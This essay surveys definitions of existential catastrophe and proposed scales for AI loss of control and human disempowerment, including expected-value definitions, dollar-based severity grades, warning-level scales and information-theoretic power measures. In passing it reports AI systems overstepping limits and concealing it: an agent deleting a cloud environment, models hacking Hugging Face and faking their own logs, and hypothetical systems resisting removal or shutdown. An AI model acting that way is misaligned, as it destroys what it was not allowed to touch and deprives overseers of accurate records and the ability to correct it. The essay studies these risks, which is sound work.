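*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. For example, it classes car theft as personal and endurable, and genocide as local and "terminal". An existential risk is both global and terminal, but a terminal risk need not kill anyone. Bostrom's examples include life imprisonment and permanent enslavement, because both radically reduce people's ability to live as they would like.

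His formal definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such outcomes into four classes:

- bangs, in which intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster
- crunches, in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a far more capable form of civilization
- shrieks, in which posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable
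- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value

Only a bang is, by definition, an extinction. A world government whose surveillance made rebellion impossible could be a crunch. A small group that controlled the first superintelligent AI and imposed its own values on everyone could bring about a shriek. This would be much like the defence minister's coup on a global scale. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability.

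In 2013 Bostrom revised the definition to cover "premature" extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of life's potential for "desirable future development". He replaced his original four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation (humanity develops its technology fully but uses it very badly) and subsequent ruination (a good start that later goes to waste). People could survive permanent stagnation and flawed realisation.

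In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, he includes a permanent collapse of civilization and what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to EA Forum's *Dystopia*, he distinguishes dystopias that nobody in them wants, those that some people want and enforce on the rest, and those that most people want. So under his definition, an existential catastrophe can happen without mass death, and even if most people want the outcome.

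The definitions also require an outcome to be permanent and global. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, though "extremely horrible", because humanity could recover. Ord excludes new dark ages for the same reason. If people lost control of their AI systems for fifty years and then regained it, that would probably not count. The imaginary country that handed its decisions to AI would not count either, because it is only one country. Bostrom's grid would class it as local and terminal. It would be existential only if the whole world had done the same and could never undo it.

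### How "existential" came to mean "extinction"

Measuring risks in deaths and dollars comes from the related idea of global catastrophic risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković used the term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. For illustration, they said that an event that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of damage was too small to qualify, while one that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars was large enough. They left the range in between vague. Even so, their list of candidates included worldwide tyrannies. According to *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015), the book kept existential risk as a separate category for events that are terminal and affect later generations.

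Many other writers use the term less carefully. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* observes that people more often use it for extinction alone, and quotes the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described a threat to "the existence of our entire species". *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, acknowledges irrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but covers only extinction and treats "existential risk" and "extinction" as interchangeable. That is sensible for a review of extinction, but readers who meet the term there may not realize it can also include collapse and dystopia.

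American law also uses the narrow meaning. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority.

The two ideas seem to have merged without anyone deciding that they should. Once "existential" means that everyone dies, it is natural to treat a catastrophe as a smaller version of the same thing, on a scale that runs from California's threshold of 50 victims to the whole human population. Permanent disempowerment does not fit on that scale, even though Bostrom put outcomes of this kind in the same class as extinction.

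| Definition | A pandemic kills 10 million people and the world recovers | A cruel dictatorship rules the world forever | The whole world hands its decisions to AI, comfortably and forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, Bostrom and Ord | No | Yes | Only if losing self-government destroys most of what matters |
| Global catastrophic risk, Bostrom and Ćirković | Yes | Yes | Probably not, since people are well off |
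| Existential risk, US Act of 2022 | No | No | No |

### A dictatorship that might fall

The broader definitions are hard to apply because they depend on permanence, which nobody can observe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If this does not count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event that people have reason to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary.

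They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The takeover qualifies immediately because it makes good futures much less likely. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises, and they call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe".

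Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, thinks definitions based on "potential" need the same correction. Suppose potential means the value of the best future that is still possible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling leaves that future possible, so no potential is lost. Even extinction might not reduce potential in this sense, since a quantum fluctuation could in theory put every atom back where it was. Ord considers another reading, in which potential is the value humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible from now on. Greaves objects that this reading assumes people would act well, when many catastrophes are worrying precisely because they would not.

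She prefers to use expected value openly and to take extinction as the benchmark. An event C counts if

V(now) − V(C) > α × [V(now) − V(X)]

V(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) is its expected value if C happened, and V(X) is its value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α sets how close to extinction an event must come. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

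In an invented example, extinction has a value of 0 and the future as it stands has a value of 100. A cruel dictatorship that lasted would be worth 5, and people would have a 1% chance of overthrowing it and regaining their old prospects.

V(C) = 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95

The takeover destroys about 94% of the expected value of the future, so it counts as an existential catastrophe whether α is set at 50% or 90%, even if nobody dies.

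Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, the definition could include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all before 2200, causing as great a loss as extinction, even if life then returned to normal. She thinks it useful to exclude such fanciful cases because the real dangers would make the whole of the future worse. A dictatorship with a small chance of escape still meets the definition if the loss of expected value is permanent.

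### What is self-government worth?

The dictatorship was an easy case because almost everyone agrees that permanent cruelty is bad. It is harder to value a world in which every country has made the comfortable hand-over to AI, again with a 1% chance of reversing it. People there are healthy, rich and safe. Someone who cares only about well-being might value this world at 90 if it lasted, while someone who thinks that a species unable to choose its own course has lost most of what made its future worthwhile might value it at 30.

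| Value of the world if the hand-over lasts | Expected value after the hand-over | Loss | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90.1 | 9.9% | No |
| 30 | 30.7 | 69.3% | Yes if α is 50%, no if it is 90% |

The two evaluators agree on every fact, including the probability of reversal, and differ only about what matters. The definitions therefore allow non-lethal loss of human control to count as an existential catastrophe but don't settle whether it does. Greaves's examples mostly involve a large fall in total welfare, though in a footnote she allows that a big enough loss of another kind of value could qualify.

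Bostrom raised this difficulty in 2002 but left it unsolved. He wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. For example, if the desirable future is one that people alive today get to enjoy, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader complained that the expected-value definition depends entirely on the word "value", which is opaque. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already answered this in part by noting that "value" plays the same role in their definition as "desirable" does in Bostrom's. That is true, but it only shows that Bostrom's older definition had the same weakness. *Democratising Risk* goes further and urges scholars of existential risk to be open about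 their moral assumptions and to make the field's judgements more democratic.

Whether a non-lethal outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends on a judgement about value, but some outcomes are terrible on nearly any view. Bostrom made this point about shrieks, and Greaves makes a similar one about extinction. Some philosophers doubt that an early end to humanity would be very bad, or even bad, given how people treat animals or how much suffering the future might hold. Many of them would still dread a permanent totalitarian takeover. Extinction is easier to recognize than disempowerment, but calling it a catastrophe also requires a judgement about value.

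### Does a catastrophe depend on what people believe?

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people disagree about those too. If an existential catastrophe is a fall in expected value, it might seem that people could cause one just by becoming more pessimistic.

Greaves tests the idea with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and advanced AI makes it impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else has reason to hope for a successful revolt, perhaps until the end of history. If the public discovered the truth, people would expect a much worse future, but the catastrophe would already have happened when the regime became permanent.

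Her solution has two parts. First, she uses evidential probabilities, which measure how likely something is given the available evidence, regardless of what anyone believes, so a bad mood doesn't change them. Second, she asks what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal, a method called counterfactual imaging. Discovering the lock-in does not make the dictatorship more secure, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe.

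Greaves accepts that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe still depends on whose evidence is used, and when. An event might be one relative to what a company knows about its own model but not relative to what a regulator knows. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind objective probabilities, which would not depend on anyone's evidence. President Kennedy seemed to be describing something like an objective probability when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But a physicist, a psychologist and a political scientist may describe the chance of a war differently, and Greaves sees no obvious way to decide whose description gives the true figure.

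Another option is to drop probabilities from the definition and call an event an existential catastrophe only if it actually destroys most of the future's value. Nobody could then be sure whether a dictatorship qualified until it had either fallen or lasted as long as humanity did. This matters less than it may seem for a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company has to estimate a risk under either definition. It can estimate how likely a model is to cause a permanent loss without being able to confirm one, although it is hard to estimate how long a loss would last.

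### Three kinds of disempowerment

A company would also need to know what people might lose. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three results of AI systems actively seizing power.

Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach has power over how the team trains and who plays where, but this is not domination because the coach uses it with the players' consent and for their benefit.

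Under incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives for themselves, because they cannot get food and shelter, form relationships or do anything they find meaningful.

Disenfranchisement happens at the level of the species, when humans no longer have much influence over how civilization develops.

One can occur without the others. An AI system might direct human labour by growing rich and paying good wages, which could leave its employees better able to run their daily lives. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep the Earth and flourish there while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity has lost nearly all its influence over the larger civilization, but nobody is hungry or under orders. Bales admits that some people would not call this disempowerment.

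Bales thinks disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives no longer make the decisions. He also thinks extinction would almost certainly disenfranchise humanity. A framework that counts only deaths would treat disenfranchisement as a warning sign, whereas Bales treats it as an outcome in its own right. He mostly leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, and whether some cases might be good.

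Disempowerment is also not always existential. Bales suggests that AI systems might dominate people only while human labour is useful to them or human resistance is a threat, and leave people alone once the systems are much more capable. He doubts the most radical scenarios, which generally require systems that pursue vast goals over long periods and never have enough resources. His paper deliberately leaves out two other routes to disempowerment, in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power, or the world becomes too complex for people to steer. The imaginary country is closer to the second, and to the process that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in the economy, culture and the state in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

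### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about death and disempowerment in a single question. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

That figure doesn't show how much of the danger is lethal. One researcher might think there is a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that people survive but are disempowered, and another might think the reverse. Both would answer 5%. A framework that prevented every mass-casualty disaster would remove most of the danger the first researcher sees, but perhaps a fifth of the danger the second sees. Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* combines the outcomes differently, by treating extinction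 as one example of permanent disempowerment.

Small changes in wording may also matter. AI Impacts asked another group of researchers the same question but specified that the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% in the first group, although the narrower question covers only some of the ways AI could lead to such an outcome and so the probability should be lower. Because 5% and 10% are both popular round numbers, a modest shift in opinion could account for the doubling.

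In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, using a question that did not mention death. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The median answer among 44 respondents was 30%. The wording may not be the only reason this figure is higher, since people who choose to work on AI risk are probably more worried about it than other researchers.

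Respondents also had to decide what "drastically" meant. In the online discussion *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future...*, one participant noted that some people would consider a future with 90% of its possible value a success, while some respondents apparently took a drastic loss to mean at least 30%, or at least 50%. The participant proposed stating a percentage in the question or asking what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost. Either change would make the answers easier to compare, but a survey would still have to ask about extinction and disempowerment separately to find out how much of the expected loss involves survivors.

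## Can loss of control be graded by how bad and how lasting it is?

Asking only about "permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves out every smaller loss of control. A graded scale would be more useful to a company, which could set a threshold far below extinction and decide in advance what to do if a model reached it. The most detailed scale so far has separate axes for severity and persistence, but its designers measured both in dollars.

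### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort harmful events into three grades.

| Grade | What happens | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about 1.4 billion dollars of economic damage | A coding agent wipes a company's database against instructions |
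| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, hard but possible to contain | Between 1.4 billion dollars and existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of hospitals and ports and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can ever contain | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

Only bounded and strict losses count as loss of control. Deviation is a name for events that fall short of it.

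Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as they fall, not standing them up again. If an AI system erased the only copy of a national archive in one second and then shut down when told to, the loss would be permanent, but the event would have almost no persistence in their sense.

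The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided what counts as a national-level event. The threshold was a billion dollars (about 1.4 billion after inflation) for a cyberattack on data, and 100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure, so an AI system that did 500 million dollars of damage to a power grid would cause a national-level event by the government's standard but only a deviation by theirs. They found no number for existential catastrophe, and their upper boundary is illustrative.

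Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see where researchers' own examples would fall, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. They could estimate the economic damage in only 12, of which eight were bounded losses, four were extinctions and none was a deviation. They infer that researchers use "loss of control" only for very large events. But people who write about dangerous AI have little reason to describe small accidents, so their absence is weak evidence. Their better argument is that the EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a deleted database could hardly have a significant impact on the European market.

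### Two axes, one number

Each scenario's position depends on a formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Stix and colleagues score damage of 1.4 billion dollars at 62 and damage of 550 trillion, roughly the dollar value they assign to extinction, at 100. Because the scenarios contained little about persistence, the team used the same dollar estimate for both the severity and persistence axes. They justify this with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. But it puts all 12 points on a diagonal line, so the second axis adds no information. They list events that are severe but brief, or mild but hard to stop, as questions for future research.

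Severity is therefore measured by economic damage, and deaths count only after they are converted into money. For a pandemic that kills at least two billion people, Stix and colleagues use a value of 50,000 dollars per life, taken from the legal scholar Richard Posner. US regulators usually value a life at more than ten million dollars. The low figure makes little difference for a pandemic that large, which is far above the lower boundary anyway. But at the same value per life, a smaller disaster that killed 20,000 people and destroyed no property would count as one billion dollars of damage and, strangely, be classed as a mere deviation.

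Non-lethal harm can also qualify if it can be given a dollar value. In one scenario, an AI email assistant gradually makes people anxious about writing to each other and distrustful of what they receive. Stix and colleagues assume that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rises by one percentage point, or 2.74 million people, and that each needs 2,305 dollars of medical care a year. The total of about 6.3 billion dollars makes this a bounded loss of control. That total includes the cost of treatment but leaves out the lost trust, so the same distrust would be classed as a deviation if treatment cost 400 dollars per person.

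Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment, but one of their four extinction scenarios comes from Dung's argument about permanent disempowerment, which he defines as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Because Dung considers extinction the most likely form, they priced his scenario as extinction. They have no price for humanity surviving without power, which they also list as an open question.

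The imaginary country that handed its decisions to AI would score very low for harm on this scale. Its AI systems are cheaper than the officials they replaced, so the country might even gain economically. Stix and colleagues suggest that later researchers could measure health or well-being instead of money, but those measures would also show little harm, because the country's people are healthy and comfortable.

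### Control by whom, over what?

Another approach is to examine what people can still achieve. Chin and colleagues define control as setting and reliably achieving attainable goals, and they exclude results that are foregone conclusions, such as the sunrise. They distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a country, from the "system" it uses to reach the goal. If someone wants an office at 20°C, that person is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system.

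Control can fail in four ways, and AI has already contributed to each:

- The entity cannot set its own goals or change them. In December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon Web Services, causing an outage of over 13 hours. Chin and colleagues interpret this as an agent re-setting its owner's goals.
- The loop of sensing, deciding and acting breaks down. In 2023, a chatbot run by an American eating-disorder charity gave harmful advice to people who were trying to get better.
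- The system lacks the capacity to deal with what happens around it. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with AI, saw the service get worse in unusual cases, and started hiring again.
- One part works against the whole. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy did not allow.

For any one goal g and system s, Chin and colleagues treat control as a yes-or-no function, f(g, s), where "yes" means that the goal is plausible and the system is likely to achieve it. Degrees of control appear when an analyst looks at many people and many goals, some of which matter more than others. The crew of the *Titanic* lost control of the ship when five compartments flooded, one too many for it to stay afloat, and most of the people on board died. The survivors lost their luggage and arrived late, but they achieved the more important goals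 of staying alive and reaching America. An analyst could grade severity by how important the lost goals are, without measuring it in dollars.

This approach also makes control measurable without testing any model. Engineers already set targets such as having equipment work 95% of the time. To exclude foregone conclusions, a researcher could compare what happens when people pursue a goal with what happens when they do nothing:

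control over g = P(g if they pursue it) − P(g if they do nothing)

Chin and colleagues do not give this formula, but it fits their definition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the imaginary country's first year a change to the benefit rules has a 90% chance of taking effect if a minister orders it and a 10% chance if nobody does. By the twentieth year, the chances are 25% and 15%. The minister's control, measured as the difference between the two chances, has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, even if every benefit payment has arrived on time.

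A researcher could also measure how much people can do after the AI is taken away. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fractions with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant.

The word "attainable" weakens the definition, because someone who gives up every hopeless ambition and reliably achieves the modest ones that remain still counts as being in control. If the citizens of the imaginary country stopped wanting to change its direction, they would satisfy the definition better than the frustrated government they elected. A company or regulator could avoid this by fixing a list of goals beforehand, such as being able to replace a government and have the new one's decisions carried out. It would then have to defend its list, and people disagree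 about which goals matter. A single score for the country would also hide who had gained control and who had lost it, as when a coup gives the defence minister more and the voters less.

### Sudden and gradual loss

Chin, the lead author of that paper, had earlier tried to describe catastrophic risks without ranking them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies six risks, including sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions.

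| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental harm | Either | Accidental |
| Competency | AI succeeding at something unwanted, or failing at something wanted | Succeeding | Unclear |
| Entity | Harm caused by people, AI or both | AI | Any of these |
| Polarity | One agent or many | One | Many |
| Linearity | A straight causal chain, or feedback and cascades | Straight chain | Feedback and cascades |
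| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders | Those involved | Those involved |
| Order | Direct or knock-on effects | Direct | Unclear |

Two entries are "unclear" because Chin's text allows either answer while his summary table gives only one. The classification has no dimension for severity or persistence, and Chin assigns no probabilities. A company could use it to choose a remedy, but not to decide how bad a loss of control must be before it acts.

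The remedy depends on the path to harm. In Chin's example of sudden loss, a superintelligent AI system makes biological weapons and drones and wipes out humanity, so the best protection is to stop development before such a system exists. In his example of gradual loss, capable AI displaces human workers until people lose their autonomy and cannot afford basic necessities. Few people would want to prevent AI from becoming useful, so most of the protection has to come later, from how society adopts AI and supports people's incomes. The capability tiers in company frameworks work at the early stage, so they suit sudden loss much better than gradual loss.

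### Two events on four scales

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It uses a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 and seven warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorized acquisition of resources. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At Level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3 these form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and large-scale harm occurs.

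The levels describe the overall state of AI, but they can also be tried on single events. The table compares the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 with the breach in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face and faked parts of their own logs. In the crash, a large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and American shares lost almost a trillion dollars in value and recovered, all in under half an hour. The crash was a failure of ordinary software, so the table applies scales designed for AI to it only for comparison.

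| Scale | Flash Crash, 2010 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Bounded loss at the lowest point, probably a deviation after the recovery | Deviation |
| Chin and colleagues | Loss of control for people who had to sell that afternoon, but not for long-term savers | Loss of control for OpenAI over its test and for Hugging Face over its security |
| Chin | A precedent for gradual loss | Closer to sudden loss |
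| Institute for Security and Technology | Level 0 | Between Level 2 and Level 4 |

Chin uses the crash as his precedent for gradual loss of control. The crash lasted only minutes, but "gradual" refers to the years in which traders handed the market over to algorithms and came to depend on them.

The two scales differ most on the breach. It falls in the lowest grade on Stix and colleagues' scale because it did little economic damage. On the Institute's scale, the fact that it was an isolated incident suggests Level 2, but the concealment and several simultaneous warning signs suggest Level 4. It is unclear from the Institute's summary whether an event must meet every condition for a level. Stix and colleagues grade the harm an event has done, whereas the Institute mostly grades evidence that worse may follow. Stix and colleagues accept that a deviation can be an early warning of something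 much larger, but leave it to future research to identify which deviations are.

A company that wanted a threshold for non-lethal loss of control could reasonably start with the Institute's Level 4, because it requires neither deaths nor a minimum amount of damage. That threshold would still not cover the imaginary country, which would stay at Level 0 for all twenty years because its AI systems never exceed their authority.

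### Judging persistence while an event is under way

At the lowest point of the Flash Crash, an analyst using the formula would have scored it at about 81, well into the range for bounded loss. Half an hour later, most of the loss had disappeared. The dollar estimate was a poor guide to how long the loss would last because it could not show whether prices would recover.

Attempts to stop an event give better evidence. Suppose responders think there is a 10% chance that an escaped model is beyond recall. A model beyond recall defeats every attempt to shut it down, and an ordinary escaped model defeats 30% of them (these numbers are invented). After one failed attempt, the probability that the model is beyond recall is

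0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.27

After a second failure it is 55%, and after a third it is 80%. Responders could therefore set a threshold at, say, two failed attempts, before they knew how the event would end. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but three attempts with the same broken switch provide little more evidence than one. Success is also hard to interpret, because shutting down every known copy of a model does not rule out others.

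The response to an event can also change how long it lasts. Chin and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes hard when the rear wheels start to skid, which makes the skid worse. They also imagine a government whose AI border-monitoring system becomes unreliable. The government sends troops to the border while engineers repair the system, and the neighbouring country prepares for war. The original fault was modest and fixable, but an official who wrongly judges such a fault to be lasting may respond in a way that makes it lasting.

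Some losses of control produce no incident for responders to act on. Stix and colleagues describe "suspended" loss of control, in which, for example, an AI system is gathering resources but has not yet done any harm. The safeguards may be holding, or the system may not have tested them, and observers may not know which. They also warn that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can identify when it happened. In the imaginary country, no one tries to take a decision back from the AI systems for twenty years, so there are no failed attempts to learn from. The government could have discovered the loss much sooner by making one ministry work without its AI systems for a week each year.

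## Can human agency itself be measured?

Researchers have tried to measure agency more directly than by taking the AI away for a week. Some score conversations with AI models, some calculate how much a person's choices affect later events, and some track whole economies and governments. A company or regulator would want to know whether a result from any of these methods justifies stopping a deployment.

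### Scoring the assistant

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. They tested 25 AI models for six behaviours that they think support agency.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
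| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of a conventional benefit such as money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Slips one false statement into a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Wants guidance towards an answer without the answer itself | 34% |
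| Maintain social boundaries | Invites the model to become, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33% |

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies. It started each reply at ten points and deducted points for each fault, such as seven for giving a student the complete solution.

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. When users asked for a major decision, models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

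The researchers also had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human grade, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. So o3's grades are a fairly good stand-in for the average person's, but people disagree a lot about which replies support agency.

The benchmark also involves no real users, so it cannot measure whether anyone's agency rises or falls. Each test is a single message in English. One Claude model scored 67% for asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets, and say their results cannot show which models companies should deploy.

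A low score is therefore a poor reason to stop a deployment, but a large change between versions is more informative. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. A company that saw such a drop before release could reasonably delay the release until it knew the cause, even if it then decided that users wanted a friendlier model.

### What happens to users

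In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations instead. They used Anthropic's AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers did not read the conversations.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into valuing it less, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. The last case counts even if the person could have written an accurate comment, because the definition concerns what happens to people, not what they are capable of.

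A transcript seldom reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least moderate potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

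They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude confirmed their theories. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the model.

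In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or in which users left ratings. A company cannot use customer satisfaction to measure agency, because users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or made value judgements that were not authentically their own, and these users often expressed regret.

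The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A rater who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human's rating on all but those the human rated "severe".

Even so, these rates could be a sound reason to halt a rollout. Suppose a company gives a new model to some users and finds that the rate of adopted false beliefs has doubled, from 0.05% to 0.1%. About 50,000 conversations with each model would usually be enough to detect that increase, by a standard statistical calculation. The company would need to assign users at random, and some of them would already have been harmed.

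An absolute limit would be harder to defend, because nobody knows how often friends, newspapers or horoscopes have the same effects. The definition also leaves out power over the outside world. A prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values counts as situationally empowered. The citizens of the imaginary country that handed its decisions to AI would also count, if they understood how little they could change.

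### Influence in bits

A more abstract measure does cover power over the outside world. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the most information that a person's actions can carry into later states of the world. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Imagine an official who can approve or reject an application. If the decision always takes effect, anyone who sees the result knows what the official chose, and the official has 1 bit of influence.

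Now suppose an AI system replaces the official's choice with a coin toss half the time. The coin matches the choice in half of those cases, so the result is wrong 25% of the time. With two choices and an error rate e,

influence = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H is the uncertainty that the errors introduce. For e = 0.25 it is 0.81, so the official's influence falls to about 0.19 bits. It falls this far even though three-quarters of the results are still right, because an official with no influence would get half of them right by luck, and nobody can tell which results came from the coin.

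If the system marked every case in which it had tossed a coin, the official would have 0.5 bits, because half the decisions would carry full information, yet no applicant's result would change. The figure therefore depends on what the analyst includes in the "later state", which here could be only the result or also the record of how it was reached.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, identify a deeper problem: empowerment does not account for what people want. If an AI system decided every application itself but let the official choose among 1,024 letter templates, the official would have 10 bits of empowerment, but only over the choice of template.

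### Counting the goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals. For each goal that a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, and combine the results:

power = log₂ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Someone who can reliably reach any of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable control, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two gambles. The table applies both measures to the official, whose possible goals are to approve or reject the application.

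| What the AI system does | Empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out every decision | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin half the time | 0.19 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Secretly reverses every decision | 1 bit | None, since neither goal is attainable |
| Always approves, but offers 1,024 letter templates | 10 bits | 0 bits |

The secret reversal leaves empowerment at 1 bit because each choice still leads to its own distinct result, though always the wrong one.

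Heitzig and Potham also combine many people's power into a total that gives most weight to those with the least. In the simplest version, a person with w bits of power contributes −2⁻ʷ to the total. If someone loses their last two-way choice, their power falls from 1 bit to 0 and the total falls by 0.5. Any gain by one other person who started with 1 bit would raise the total by less than 0.5, too little to make up for the loss. But if two others each went from 1 bit to 3, the total would rise by 0.75, which is more than enough.

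This makes the measure sensitive to a coup that takes power from voters and gives it to a defence minister. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and require that an extra person with unlimited power add nothing to the total. Measuring only the person who uses an AI system would miss power lost by others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant can help one person while reducing a bystander's influence over what happens.

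In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tried out the measure in a small simulated grid, where a locked door blocked a simulated human. They trained a robot to increase the human's power without telling it where the human wanted to go. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

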